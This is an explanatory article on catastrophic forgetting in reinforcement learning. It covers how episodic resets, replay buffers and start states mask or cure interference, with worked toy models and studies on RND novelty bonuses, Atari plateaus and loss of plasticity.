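# Catastrophic forgetting in lifelong reinforcement learning and how episodic resets hide it

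## What forgetting is and what a reset does

Catastrophic forgetting happens when later learning causes a neural network to lose much of an ability it could still use. Researchers first described it in networks that learned sets of facts one after another. It also occurs in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from the consequences of its own actions. Forgetting is harder to see there because most experiments return the program to a starting state every few hundred or thousand steps. The program therefore keeps practicing the same early situations, and most tests begin from those situations too.

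### Reinforcement learning and its episodes

In reinforcement learning, a learner called the agent interacts step by step with its environment, which is everything outside it. At each step the environment is in some state, such as the positions of the pieces on a board or the angles of a robot's joints. The agent chooses an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, which is a single number. The agent's policy gives the probability of choosing each available action in each state. The aim is a high return, which is the sum of future rewards, usually with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 once for every step of delay.

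Many algorithms also learn a value function, an estimate of the return the agent can expect from a given state. A table can hold a separate entry for each state in a small world, but in a large one a neural network computes all the values from a single set of weights, so correcting the estimate for one state also shifts the estimates for others. This lets the agent make sensible guesses about states it has never visited, but it can also make accurate estimates worse.

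An episode is a stretch of interaction that ends and gives way to a fresh start, like one game of chess. A reset is the outside intervention that puts the environment back into a starting state, and the start-state distribution lists the possible starting states with their probabilities. In a continuing task the interaction is one unbroken stream and every reward counts. Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning*, write the two goals side by side. In a continuing task a policy should maximise the expected value of

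R(t) + γR(t+1) + γ²R(t+2) + … without end,

while in an episodic task the same sum stops when the current episode does. Leaving out the later rewards does little harm as long as all episodes come from the same distribution, because a policy that does well in one will tend to do well in the next. It does harm when the distribution drifts. Their example is a taxi-driving agent whose traffic and demand differ between the morning rush, lunchtime and the evening. If each update serves only the present hour, many updates in a row will favour the morning at the evening's expense. This explains why an agent might have no incentive to remember. An agent with the right long-term goal can still forget, because its weights are shared.

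### How new learning damages old

McCloskey and Cohen made the problem known in 1989 with an experiment that did not involve rewards. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports the results. A standard network thoroughly learned 17 sums with a one in them, from 1+1 to 9+1 and from 1+2 to 1+9, and then learned the 17 corresponding sums with a two. Within one to five learning trials on the twos, its accuracy on the ones fell from 100% to 20%. Five trials later it was 1%, and by 15 trials the network got none right. People who learn a second list of word pairs also forget some of the first, but gradually. French attributes the network's collapse to its single set of shared weights, which also lets such networks generalise.

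A linear model with two weights is enough to reproduce the effect. Its prediction for state A is w1 + w2, and the right answer is 1. Its prediction for state B is w2 alone, and the right answer is 0. The weights (w1, w2) start at (0.5, 0.5), so the model is right about A and predicts 0.5 for B. The model is then trained on B only, using gradient descent, the usual training procedure, which moves each weight in the direction that reduces the current error. Since w1 doesn't affect the prediction for B, training leaves it at 0.5 and drives w2 to 0. The model is now right about B, but its prediction for A has dropped from 1 to 0.5, although no training example concerned A.

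Alternating between the two states gives a different result. With a learning rate of 0.5, the first step on B halves w2 to 0.25, which lowers the prediction for A to 0.75. The next step, on A, corrects the error of 0.25 by adding 0.125 to both weights, giving (0.625, 0.375). The prediction for A is correct again, and the error on B is smaller than it was at the start. Each further pair of steps multiplies w2 by three quarters. After ten pairs the weights are near (0.97, 0.03), approaching (1, 0), which is correct for both states.

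Interference occurs when an update for one situation worsens the output in another because both use the same weight, as when a step on B harms the prediction for A. If nothing corrects this harm, it accumulates as forgetting. The model had enough capacity for both answers from the beginning, and only the order of training kept it from finding them.

### Measuring the loss

The usual measure is backward transfer, which Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, introduced for networks that learn T tasks in sequence. Let R(i, j) be the score on task j after the network has finished learning task i. Then

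backward transfer = [1 / (T − 1)] × Σ [R(T, i) − R(i, i)], summed over i = 1, …, T − 1.

Backward transfer is the final score on each earlier task minus the score just after the network learned that task, averaged over those tasks. A large negative value indicates catastrophic forgetting. In the two-state example, where the score is 1 minus the size of the error, A's score falls from 1 to 0.5, so backward transfer is −0.5.

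One of their tests shows how much the order of training matters in a real network. Its 20 tasks each used handwritten digits rotated by a different fixed angle. A single network reached an average accuracy of 0.89 after five passes over the data in shuffled order. With five passes over each task in turn, it reached only 0.43, and backward transfer was −0.40. Backward transfer was −0.08 with one pass per task, so training longer on each task made the forgetting worse.

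In reinforcement learning, the scores are returns or success rates. *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists a second common measure that counts only losses and treats any gain as zero. For example, if one earlier task falls from 0.9 to 0.3 while another rises from 0.5 to 0.8, backward transfer is only −0.15, but the average loss is 0.3.

Both measures require knowing when one task ended and the next began, and neither detects a loss that occurs and is reversed within a task. A low score also doesn't indicate how severe the loss is. French describes an older test that measures how long a network takes to relearn what it has lost. Some networks that appear to have forgotten everything relearn it very quickly, though later work found that others do not.

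### Forgetting without a change of task

The experiments so far changed the training data on purpose. A reinforcement learning agent can also change its own training data, because its policy determines which states it visits. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) give a simple example in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. If the agent estimates that moving left is best, most new training samples come from the left-hand side. If its estimates then shift in favour of moving right, the samples shift too, even though the game has not changed. In the two-state model, an agent that has learned to get from A to B and stay there gets new samples only from B once it arrives.

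Their remedy was a replay buffer, a store of past experience from which the algorithm draws training samples. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) traces the idea to work by Lin in 1992. Mnih and colleagues built it into the deep Q-network, or DQN, which learned to play Atari video games from the screen image. At each step DQN stores the state, the action, the reward and the next state, and then trains on a random batch of 32 stored steps. Old and new situations therefore alternate in training, much as A and B did above. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes the buffer as spreading learning over all the states seen so far. But the buffer held only the most recent million frames of a ten-million-frame run, so a situation that the agent stopped visiting eventually dropped out of its training.

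Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting Is Everywhere*, go further and find forgetting even where the data distribution never changes. They use a broader definition, under which a learner forgets if training on its own predictions, which contain nothing new to it, changes what it predicts. By this measure, a DQN learning to balance a pole on a cart forgets more while it is taking in new information than after it has settled. In their experiments with simpler networks, a moderate amount of forgetting accompanied the fastest learning. These results are good evidence that some overwriting is a normal part of training, but weaker evidence about catastrophic forgetting, because an agent's predictions can change without the agent losing any ability it still uses.

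### Loss of plasticity

A network can also lose the ability to learn anything new. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) distinguish this loss of plasticity from forgetting, which concerns old examples. In one experiment, they trained networks to tell two kinds of image apart, then repeated this with new pairs in a long series of equally hard tasks. The networks scored up to 88% on early tasks, but by the 2,000th they did about as well as a simple linear model, or worse. Each score measured only the current task, so forgetting earlier tasks could not have lowered it.

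In reinforcement learning, loss of plasticity can look like forgetting. Dohare and colleagues also trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk using PPO, a standard learning algorithm. Friction stayed constant, and the robot was reset at least every 1,000 steps. Its performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed in every episode. Most of the network's units had gone dormant, and the ant did not relearn its gait although every reset gave it another chance to practise. Both findings suggest loss of plasticity. A variant of the algorithm that keeps reinitialising little-used units did better. On a graph of rewards, the collapse under standard PPO could be mistaken for forgetting, since the ant had walked and then could not.

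### Continual reinforcement learning

"Continual" does not mean the same thing as "continuing". A task is continuing if its stream of rewards is not divided into episodes. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) defines a problem as continual if the best agents for it never stop learning.

They make this exact by first choosing a basis, which is a set of simple agents. The basis might contain every fixed policy that a certain network can express, one for each setting of its weights. Learning then means switching from one member of the basis to another as experience comes in. An agent has stopped learning if, after some possible history, it behaves like a single member forever. A continual learning agent never stops learning, and a problem is continual if every optimal agent available to the designer is a continual learning agent, so no fixed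 policy in the basis is optimal for it. Khetarpal and colleagues instead define the field by the environment, whose rewards, dynamics and other parts may change over time.

Abel and colleagues illustrate their definition with an environment that switches between ten different worlds with a probability of 0.001 per step. The worlds share the same observations. Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action, earned more reward with a constant learning rate than with one that shrank to zero.

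One objection to the definition is that the same problem can be continual under one basis and not under another. Abel and colleagues accept this but reply that memory, computing power and the choice of network fix the basis in practice. The definition also does not require an agent to retain anything, which matters more for the study of forgetting. The constant-rate learner counts as a continual learner even though it has only one set of action values and overwrites it after each switch. Whether this overwriting does much harm depends on how soon the old worlds return and how long relearning takes.

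### What a reset does

A single reset can do five different things.

- It restores a state. The pieces go back on the board, or the robot's arm goes back over the table. The other four effects follow from this one.

- It brings back old training data. Let A be the state in which every episode starts, and let the agent spend the rest of a long episode in B. At the end of the first episode the prediction for A has sunk to 0.5. The reset leads to one update on A, which repairs it completely. At the end of the second episode it has sunk only to 0.75, and at the end of the third to 0.875. Regular resets first cover up the interference and then cure it. Without them the agent stays in B, the prediction for A stays at 0.5, and no reward reveals the error. Unlike a replay buffer, a reset refreshes only the start and whatever the current policy reaches from there.

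- It rescues the agent. In the simulations of *Leave no Trace* (2017), a robot can knock a puck out of its own reach or jump off a cliff, and it then remains stuck until a reset. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) notes that resets on a preset schedule remove such states from the problem, so the agent can concentrate on learning in good ones. An agent that does badly without resets may therefore be stuck and have forgotten nothing.

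- It marks a boundary. When DQN learns from the last step of an episode, it takes the final reward as the whole of the future and adds no estimate of what comes next. Experimenters use the same moment to change the task: in a second version of the ant experiment, Dohare and colleagues altered the friction of the floor only between episodes.

- It fixes where testing begins. The ant's score was its total reward in an episode that began in a standard state. Deployed evaluation works this way, scoring a policy by its return from the start-state distribution. Such a score always depends on skill near the start, and on skill further along only if the policy gets that far. Continuing evaluation averages the rewards that an agent collects over its whole life, so an agent that never goes back to the start can forget it at no cost to its score.

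## A gridworld and an Atari game where the start is forgotten

Resets can repair the damage that later training does to what was learned about the starting state, as the two-state example showed, but only if they come often enough. In *Neuro-Inspired Fragmentation and Recall to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Curiosity*, Hwang, Hong and colleagues (2023) studied cases where they do not, using a network that estimates how new each situation is to the agent. They write that researchers usually overlook forgetting in such networks, possibly because every standard episode returns to the same starting observation. Saade, Kapturowski and colleagues (2023) had already warned in *Unlocking the Power of Representations in Long-term Novelty-based Exploration* that such networks are prone to catastrophic forgetting. Hwang and colleagues measured it directly by tracking the network's estimate for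 one fixed observation throughout training.

### Prediction error as a measure of novelty

An agent that must perform hundreds of correct actions before its first reward may never find that reward by chance. A common remedy is an exploration bonus, an extra reward that is larger in unfamiliar states. In a small world, the program can count visits to each state and give a bonus of, for example, 1/√n on the n-th visit. Counting fails with video game images because almost no image repeats exactly.

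*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards et al., 2018) replaced the count with a neural network's error. The method, usually called RND, has four steps.

1. Before training, the program creates a target network with random weights and never changes them. The target turns an observation x into a list of numbers f(x). The numbers have no meaning, but the same x always gives the same list.
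2. A second network, the predictor, computes its own list g(x) from the same observation.
3. When the agent reaches x, it receives the bonus ‖g(x) − f(x)‖², the squared distance between the two lists.
4. The program then trains the predictor to reduce this distance on the observations that the agent has just collected.

Each visit should therefore bring the two lists closer together and shrink the bonus, while observations unlike the training data should keep a large bonus. Burda and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits. They trained a predictor on a mixture of zeros and a second digit, and its error on new images of the second digit fell as they added more of that digit to the mixture. The method also worked in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards, where the agent averaged 8,152 points, compared with 2,497 for the same learning algorithm without the bonus and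 4,753 for an average human player.

Burda and colleagues list four causes of prediction error: too few similar training examples, randomness in the target, a network that cannot express the answer, and a training process that fails to find it. Only the lack of examples indicates novelty. A fixed target network removes the randomness, and the designer can make the predictor large enough to copy that network. Training can still fail, and forgetting is one way it does, since later updates can undo what the predictor has learned. The digit test could not reveal forgetting because its training data mixed the two digits.

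Hwang and colleagues state the underlying assumption as a rule that the bonus for a given state only goes down. Count-based bonuses follow this rule by construction, and bonuses based on prediction error often come close. In *Curiosity-Critic* (2026), RND received the row and column of each cell in a grid, and its error decayed with repeated visits much as a count-based bonus would. But *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) points out that the speed of this decay has no clear definition, since it depends on how the network learns.

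### A start cell that only a reset can reach

To find out when the rule fails, Hwang and colleagues built a 10-by-10 grid and gave each cell its own observation, a list of 32 random numbers between 0 and 1. The agent starts in the centre and moves up, down, left or right at random. It cannot return to the start cell after leaving it, so it sees the start observation again only after a reset. At every step, the program trains the RND predictor only on the current observation. Each setting has three runs of one million steps, each with a different random seed.

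They compared a run without resets, a run with 200-step episodes, and a run whose episodes start at 10 steps and lengthen by 10 each time. In the run without resets, they kept a copy of the start observation and measured the predictor's error on it every 200 steps. In the other two, they measured the error whenever a reset returned the agent to the start. The numbers of visits below are calculated from the episode lengths.

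| Resets | Visits to the start in a million steps | Longest gap between visits | Error at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | no second visit | rises |
| Every 200 steps | 5,000 | 200 steps | falls |
| After 10, 20, 30, … steps | 447 | 4,460 steps | rises |

The first n lengthening episodes take 10 + 20 + … + 10n = 5n(n + 1) steps, which reaches a million when n is about 447, so a million-step run has about 447 visits. The gap between visits grows past 200 steps after the 20th episode, only 2,100 steps into the run. About 316 of the visits fall in the first half of the run and 131 in the second.

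Forgetting returns in this setting because each reset still gives the predictor only one update on the start, while the number of updates on other cells between two resets keeps growing. A simple model shows the balance. Suppose that one visit halves the error at the start, and that each step elsewhere closes 0.05% of the distance between the current error and a ceiling E, which is the error of a predictor that has lost the start completely. If every gap lasts H steps, the error just before each reset settles at

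E × (1 − q) / (1 − q/2), where q = 0.9995^H.

This is 0.17E for gaps of 200 steps and 0.94E for gaps of 4,460 steps. With the longer gaps, each reset repairs half of the error and the next episode undoes almost all of the repair. The two rates are invented, but any similar pair gives the same pattern. Resets must be frequent relative to the speed of interference to protect the start, because a reset that comes too late only interrupts the forgetting.

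Cells interfere with each other even though their random observations are unrelated, because the numbers in each observation's list are all positive. The cosine similarity of two such lists averages about 0.75, where 1 means they point in the same direction and 0 means they are perpendicular. An update for one cell therefore changes the predictor's output for all the others.

The run without resets is weaker evidence of forgetting than the later rise in its error suggests. The predictor gets only one update on the start observation, at a learning rate of 0.001, so it learns little that it could forget. The lengthening episodes are a better test because they begin with 20 visits to the start in quick succession.

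The forgetting also depends heavily on the ban on returning to the start. Without the ban, an agent moving at random on 100 cells would step on the start about once every 100 steps, or about 10,000 times in a run without resets. That is twice as many visits as resets every 200 steps provide. The ban makes more sense as a stand-in for a large world or a one-way journey. On a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 cells, the same random walk would return to its starting cell about once every million steps.

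### How many starts a buffer holds

The grid experiment uses no replay buffer, so the agent trains on each observation only once. If episodes last H steps, a buffer of the last N steps contains about N/H samples of the start. For example, a buffer of a million steps contains about 1,000 samples of the start when episodes last 1,000 steps.

The start makes up 1/H of the samples regardless of the buffer's size, N, so when H is 1,000, about one in 31 random batches of 32 steps includes it. That size only affects how long the start stays in the buffer after the last reset, which is N steps. If episodes grow longer than N, the buffer contains no sample of the start for part of each episode, and during that time the start is as unprotected as in the grid.

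*Curious Replay for Model-based Adaptation* (2023) gives evidence that old samples protect against forgetting. It tested Plan2Explore, an agent that explores to improve its model of the world. An object entered the agent's environment after 500,000 steps and disappeared after 1.5 million. With a large buffer of old experience, the model's error on test episodes showed no sign that it was forgetting the object. When the experimenters emptied the buffer as the object disappeared, the error rose sharply.

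An RND bonus can also remain useful without timed resets. In *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic*, Farrahi and Mahmood (2025) removed the resets that normally return a simulated robot to its starting pose after a fixed number of steps. A robot arm and a four-legged robot in a corridor then learned much more slowly or failed. Adding an RND bonus to batches from a replay buffer recovered the lost performance. These robots could return to earlier positions on their own. Farrahi and Mahmood measured the reward the robots collected, so the result shows that the bonus still encouraged exploration, but not whether the predictor's error rose at the original starting pose.

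### The first frame of Jamesbond

In the Atari game Jamesbond, the agent can travel in only one direction, and every episode opens with the same image. Hwang and colleagues trained an agent with RND for 100 million frames and recorded the novelty bonus at that opening image. The bonus kept rising, even though the image should have been among the most familiar in the game.

Their explanation is the same as for the lengthening episodes in the grid, except that here the agent lengthens its own episodes. As it improves, it survives longer and reaches more scenes, so it practices the opening less often, with more updates on other images in between. Each training batch contained 4,096 steps, 128 from each of 32 copies of the game running in parallel. If the copies are at different points in their episodes, the N/H estimate gives about eight openings per batch when episodes last 500 steps and two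 when they last 2,000.

In a second test, Hwang and colleagues held the images fixed. They recorded one episode played by the agent after 20 million frames of training, picked out moments just before it died, and computed the RND bonus for those images with the predictors from 20, 60 and 100 million frames. The bonus was lower at 60 million than at 20 million, as expected after more training, but by 100 million it had risen again. They suggest that the agent was by then reaching the ocean more often, where it met a new background and new enemies such as frogmen and small submarines, and that training on these scenes worsened the predictor's output for the earlier ones.

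Slow learning does not easily explain this pattern, since the error had already fallen before it rose. But something other than overwritten weights could have caused the rise. In the method of Burda and colleagues, the program subtracts a running average of past images from each new image and divides by their running spread before passing the result to both networks. When the agent reaches new scenery, these statistics change, so the networks receive different numbers for the same opening image. The program also divides the bonus by a running measure of its size, so a constant error can produce a growing bonus if errors elsewhere shrink. Hwang and colleagues say that they took their remaining settings from RND. They also tested a remedy called FARCuriosity, which uses separate predictors for different parts of a game, and report that the bonus at the opening image then stayed almost level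 after a short early rise. That favours forgetting as the main cause, though a run with the normalisation statistics frozen would be a more direct check.

A rising bonus can encourage the wrong behavior. Hwang and colleagues note that a high bonus just before death rewards the agent for getting killed. RND could add to the problem because it keeps counting bonuses past "game over". Burda and colleagues chose this design because it improved exploration, but it also means that a large bonus in the opening scene would make an early death more attractive. In Jamesbond, RND did no better than the same algorithm without a bonus, averaging 2,946 points against 3,061.

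Jamesbond is also an extreme case. Hwang and colleagues measured how much the picture varies during play in 16 Atari games, and Jamesbond tied for the highest value at 30.4, compared with 2.2 for Pong and 1.6 for Tennis. They argue that RND does not forget in Breakout, where the same bricks reappear once the agent has cleared them. The forgetting of Jamesbond's opening image shows that resets can fail to prevent forgetting of the start in a standard benchmark, but it gives little idea of how often they fail.

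### When visit counts decay

It is hard to tell from Jamesbond how much of an agent's poor score comes from forgetting. Hwang and colleagues therefore ran another experiment in which they could set the amount of forgetting themselves. They dropped the predictor and paid a bonus of 1/√N, where N is the number of visits to an observation. On every iteration the program updated each count by

N ← γN + b,

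with b equal to 1 for the observation that the agent was visiting and 0 for the rest. With γ = 1 the counts are exact. With γ = 0.9995 they lose 0.05% per iteration, and with γ = 0.999 they lose 0.1%.

In MultiRoom-N6, the agent must cross six rooms, opening the doors between them, and reach a goal within 120 steps. The layout changes every episode, and the agent sees only the 7 by 7 cells around its position. Reaching the goal sooner earns a higher reward, up to 1. After 10 million steps, the agent with exact counts averaged a reward of about 0.6, while an agent with no bonus had not learned the task. A decay of 0.05% lowered the average reward, and 0.1% brought it almost to zero.

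Hwang and colleagues conclude that even slight forgetting is dangerous, but losses of this size compound quickly. If an iteration is one step, a decay of 0.1% halves a count in 693 steps, or about six episodes. For an observation that turns up once every 120 steps, the exact count after 10 million steps is about 83,000, and the bonus has shrunk to 0.003. With a decay of 0.1%, the count settles near 8 and the bonus stays near 0.35. With a decay of 0.05%, they settle near 17 and 0.24. The agent in this test forgets nearly everything from more than a few dozen episodes ago. The experiment is good evidence that a bonus that never fades can ruin exploration, but it is less informative about RND, because a neural network doesn't lose all observations at one steady rate.

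Saade and colleagues found the opposite effect with the same rate of decay. Their method, RECODE, groups similar observations into clusters and keeps a visit count for each. In their Atari experiments, it multiplied every count by 0.999 at each step. When they switched the decay off, performance dropped significantly, especially in Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall!. The network that encoded the images was still learning, so old clusters gradually stopped matching anything the agent could see, and the decay helped clear them out. When they trained the encoding network beforehand and froze it, the method did about as well without decay.

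Part of the difference is that RECODE's decaying counts have a minimum, unlike the counts in MultiRoom. RECODE adds 1 to the count of every cluster before computing the bonus, so a place with a surviving cluster still registers as visited even when its count has decayed to zero. In an agent that had learned to reach the end of Pitfall!, some clusters were thousands of episodes old.

### Losing track of novelty and losing a skill

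The predictor in these experiments does not choose actions. In the grid the policy is random throughout, so the agent has no skill to lose, and a larger bonus cannot change where it goes. An agent that follows its bonus might return to a region the predictor has forgotten, because the bonus there rises, and so restore what the predictor lost. *Knowledge Retention for Continual Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this effect on purpose, with a bonus that is high in states that an earlier, frozen copy of the agent's world model predicts well and the current model predicts badly. The method freezes the copy at the end of each task, so it needs to know when a task ends. The agent must also be able to return to earlier states, which neither the grid nor Jamesbond allows within an episode.

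A policy's forgetting can do harm even when the novelty estimate is accurate. *Go-Explore* (2019) describes an agent that leaves one part of a maze half explored and turns to another. Later training may erase its knowledge of how to reach the unexplored part. Because the path there is already familiar, it carries little or no novelty bonus, and nothing draws the agent back. A novelty predictor that forgot the path would help here by restoring the bonus.

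Testing whether an agent has kept a skill requires letting it act from the beginning again. *ASH* (2026) did this with an agent trained on Pokémon Emerald, a long adventure game. The final agent played from the start for 1.3 million steps and passed the game's milestones faster than it had during the original learning run, so it had kept its early skills after learning the later stages. In Jamesbond, by contrast, Hwang and colleagues measured only the novelty bonus at the opening image. An agent could still play the opening well even if its predictor produced a high bonus there.

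## Atari agents that stop improving because new learning damages old

The opening image of Jamesbond gave evidence of forgetting in a network that estimates novelty. In *On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games*, Fedus, Ghosh and colleagues (2020) looked for similar damage in the network that chooses the agent's actions. Researchers had usually treated each Atari game as a single task, even when they trained one agent on several games in sequence. Fedus and colleagues asked whether one game can contain several tasks that interfere with each other, even though every "game over" sends the agent back to the start. Such interference may not look like forgetting on a graph of scores, because the score may stop rising instead of falling.

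### A plateau at 6,600 points

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player moves through a series of rooms full of enemies and obstacles. Fedus and colleagues trained Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, on the game with an exploration bonus. The agent's score stopped rising at about 6,600 points. Neither longer training nor a wider network with the capacity of two Rainbow agents reliably raised it.

They then trained a second agent that started every episode where the first had stalled. The second agent reliably got further, and it did equally well whether it began with the first agent's weights or random ones. With repeated resets, the highest score they recorded was 14,500. They call this result the Memento observation, after a film about a man with amnesia who has to work out what to do without remembering how he got there.

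The plateau at 6,600 points came from this agent rather than the game, since other programs have passed that score from the ordinary start. The RND agent of Burda and colleagues did so on average, and DeepMind (2020) reported that its Agent57 beat the human baseline on the hardest Atari games.

Fedus and colleagues attribute the plateau to interference. The agent occasionally gets past 6,600 points and stores the experience. Training on that experience changes weights that the early rooms also depend on, so the agent plays those rooms worse. Fewer episodes then reach the new region, and the samples from it drop out of the replay buffer. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) had already described a similar problem. The things an agent already does well can dominate its training data, so it learns one thing at a time, with a plateau in between, even where learning several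 in parallel would be better.

If this explanation is right, ordinary resets help keep the score flat. Each reset returns the agent to the first room, where it can relearn what it has just lost, but relearning may overwrite the later skill it had begun to learn. The score ends up near its old level, and the graph shows little sign that the agent learned anything in between.

### The experiment on the whole Atari suite

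Fedus and colleagues automated the procedure and ran it across the Atari suite, using Rainbow without the novelty bonus and also plain DQN.

1. They train an agent in the usual way, for 200 million frames, and take one of its episodes.
2. They add up the points at each step and find the earliest step at which the total reaches its maximum for that episode. The agent earns nothing more after this step, so later states would only bring it closer to the end of the game.
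3. They save the state of the game at that step and copy the agent's network.
4. They start every episode of the copy from the saved state and train it separately, so its updates leave the original network unchanged.

| Agent | Baseline | Median change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of Rainbow, one late starting state | Rainbow | +25.0% |
| Copy of Rainbow, several late starting states | Rainbow | +11.9% |
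| Rainbow trained for 400 million frames | Rainbow | +3.3% |
| Rainbow with doubled capacity | Rainbow | +7.4% |
| Copy of DQN, one late starting state | DQN | +17% |

With a single starting state, the copy of Rainbow beat the original in 75% of the games. It needed fewer than 25 million frames to match the best performance that the longer-trained agents reached with 200 million extra frames. Doubling capacity produced a median gain of 7.4% according to the main text, but no gain according to a caption in the appendix. Both figures are far below 25%.

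When the copy did not improve, it was usually because it started in a bad state, sometimes one it could not escape. Using several late states avoided some of these traps, and a larger share of games improved, although the median gain fell. In an earlier test on Private Eye, the score dropped slightly because the game's countdown timer was already running when the experimenters saved the state.

Some of the 25% may be points that the copy didn't have to learn to earn, because the agent had already scored them by the time of the saved state. According to one description of the procedure, that state comes from the highest-scoring episode in the buffer. If the earlier points count towards the copy's total, the copy starts ahead of the original's average. They can't explain all of the 25%, though, because the copy's lead kept growing as it trained.

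### Prediction errors in different parts of a game

A gain in score is only indirect evidence of interference. Fedus and colleagues also measured how training on one part of a game changes the network's predictions in the others. DQN learns Q(s, a), an estimate of the return after taking action a in state s. Its error on a stored step is

r + γ max Q⁻(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the next actions a′, and Q⁻ is an older copy of the network that the program renews every 2,000 updates. Rainbow uses a related error for predictions of the whole spread of possible returns.

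They divided each game into segments by the score so far. In Montezuma's Revenge, for example, collecting the first key begins a new segment. They then trained the network for 2,000 updates on stored steps from one segment and recorded how the errors changed in every segment. Q⁻ stays fixed during these updates, so the targets do not move, and any change in the other segments' errors must come from the shared weights. The test is much like training the two-weight model on B and checking its prediction for A.

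In Pong, training on one segment lowered the errors in almost all the others, which makes sense because a rally looks much the same at 5 points as at 15. Qbert gave a similar result, except that training on later segments raised the errors in the opening one. The copies had gained little in either game. In Montezuma's Revenge, training on one segment reduced that segment's errors and raised those of the others. Breakout showed widespread interference too, and training on later segments damaged earlier ones more than training on earlier segments damaged later ones.

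Qbert suggests that interference need not hold back the score, since the segment that suffers is the opening, which the agent practises again after every reset. The Breakout result is more surprising, because Hwang and colleagues had argued that the game's recurring bricks keep RND from forgetting. But two screens can look almost alike and still lead to different returns, so the similarity that protects RND's novelty estimates may worsen interference between the value network's estimates.

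The pattern fits the explanation, but it rests on detailed results for four games. The test is also harsher than normal training, which usually mixes segments, though it isn't entirely artificial. Fedus and colleagues tracked what Rainbow sampled in Montezuma's Revenge. Early on, it trained almost entirely on the first segment, then on a mixture, and later mostly on the last segment it had discovered. After that it swung back and forth between segments. This happens partly because Rainbow's prioritised buffer picks steps with large errors more often. Fedus and colleagues note that uniform sampling can also drift, because an agent exploring a new area may produce most of its experience there.

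Larger prediction errors do not always mean worse play. The agent picks the action with the highest estimate, so an update that adds 10 to the estimate of every action in a state changes the error there without changing the agent's choice.

### Less interference or a better start

Training the copy can't damage the original's early play. But the copy also starts from a new point, so it can practise the later rooms without first surviving the early ones, and this could raise its score even if there were no interference.

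Several experiments show that changing the starting states can help by itself. In *Exploring Restart Distributions*, Tavakoli, Levdik and colleagues (2018) trained simulated agents with PPO, taking 10% of the training steps from episodes that began in stored states. Performance improved in all four environments, especially where exploration was hard, even though they tested every policy from the ordinary start. *A State-Distribution Matching Approach to Non-Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compared ordinary starting states with states that an optimal policy would visit, using a robot table-tidying task. Starting from the latter sped up learning and raised performance by nearly 18%.

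In the most relevant example, which Tavakoli and colleagues describe, Salimans and Chen trained a standard agent on Montezuma's Revenge by restarting it from states along one expert's playthrough, and reported high performance. The agent had no second network to protect what it had learned about the early game. This shows that better starting states can get an agent a long way in the game that provides the main evidence for interference. It doesn't rule out interference, because restarts spread along the route also keep every part of the game in the training data.

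Fedus and colleagues reply that the first agent's replay buffer already contained experience from beyond 6,600 points, so they argue that poor exploration was not what held it back. This is good evidence that the agent could reach the later region, but it doesn't show that the agent got enough practice there. To illustrate with invented rates, suppose that one episode in 100 passes the plateau and spends 50 of its 1,000 steps beyond it. Samples from the later region then make up one in 2,000 of the buffer, and with uniform sampling only about one in 62 batches of 32 samples contains any. A prioritised buffer would draw them more often, but the copy starts every episode in that region, so the first agent could still have had far less chance to learn it.

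*Is Exploration or Optimization the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (Berseth, 2025) compared the best experience that agents generated with the average performance of the policies they learned. Across several environments and algorithms, the best experience was two to three times better. Some of this gap may be luck, since the best of many episodes will beat the average whenever outcomes vary. Berseth concludes that agents often fail to learn from good data they already have, which supports the reply by Fedus and colleagues. The comparison can't show whether interference or some other training problem causes this failure.

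*MEMENTO*, an earlier workshop talk on the same observation, better addresses the objection about starting points. It describes a single agent that learned a separate value function for each score segment of Montezuma's Revenge and learned better than the original agent. The experimenters then distilled these value functions into one network of the original size by training it to reproduce their outputs. The original network could therefore represent a better solution than the one it had learned, much as the two-weight model could represent both right answers. Because none of the separate value functions had a permanent late start, reduced interference is the more natural explanation for the improvement.

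For Montezuma's Revenge, this result and the prediction errors are together fairly strong evidence that interference contributed to the plateau. The median gain of 25% across the suite is harder to interpret because it could come from less interference, from the copies starting later, or from both.

### Other causes of a plateau

Later work has not settled how many plateaus come from interference. *Measuring and Mitigating Interference in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that agents based on DQN can stop improving in Atari games, "presumably due to interference". Loss of plasticity is the main rival explanation, and Nikishin, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection*, devised a test for it. Partway through training they freeze the last two layers of the network, h, and add two identical new sets of layers with random weights. One of the new sets,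 h₁, can learn, while the other, h₂, stays frozen. The output becomes

h(x) + h₁(x) − h₂(x).

The new terms cancel at first, so the switch does not immediately change the agent's behaviour. The number of trainable weights also stays the same. If the agent then scores higher than an unaltered one, the old weights had probably lost some of their ability to learn.

They applied the test to Double DQN, a variant of DQN, on 57 Atari games. Twelve games improved consistently, 18 improved slightly, 24 hardly changed and three got worse. In Phoenix, the score had stopped rising, and the new weights doubled the final return. The agent kept its ordinary starting states, and h₁ affects the output in every part of the game, so neither a later start nor separation between segments can explain this gain.

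Breakout also improved consistently, although Fedus and colleagues had found interference there, so both problems may limit the score. Pong, Qbert and Montezuma's Revenge hardly changed. The Montezuma's Revenge result is weak evidence because Double DQN had no novelty bonus and may never have reached the region where Rainbow stalled. The random-weight test by Fedus and colleagues is more useful. If worn-out weights had caused the plateau at 6,600, a second agent with fresh weights should have done better than one with the old weights, but the two did equally well.

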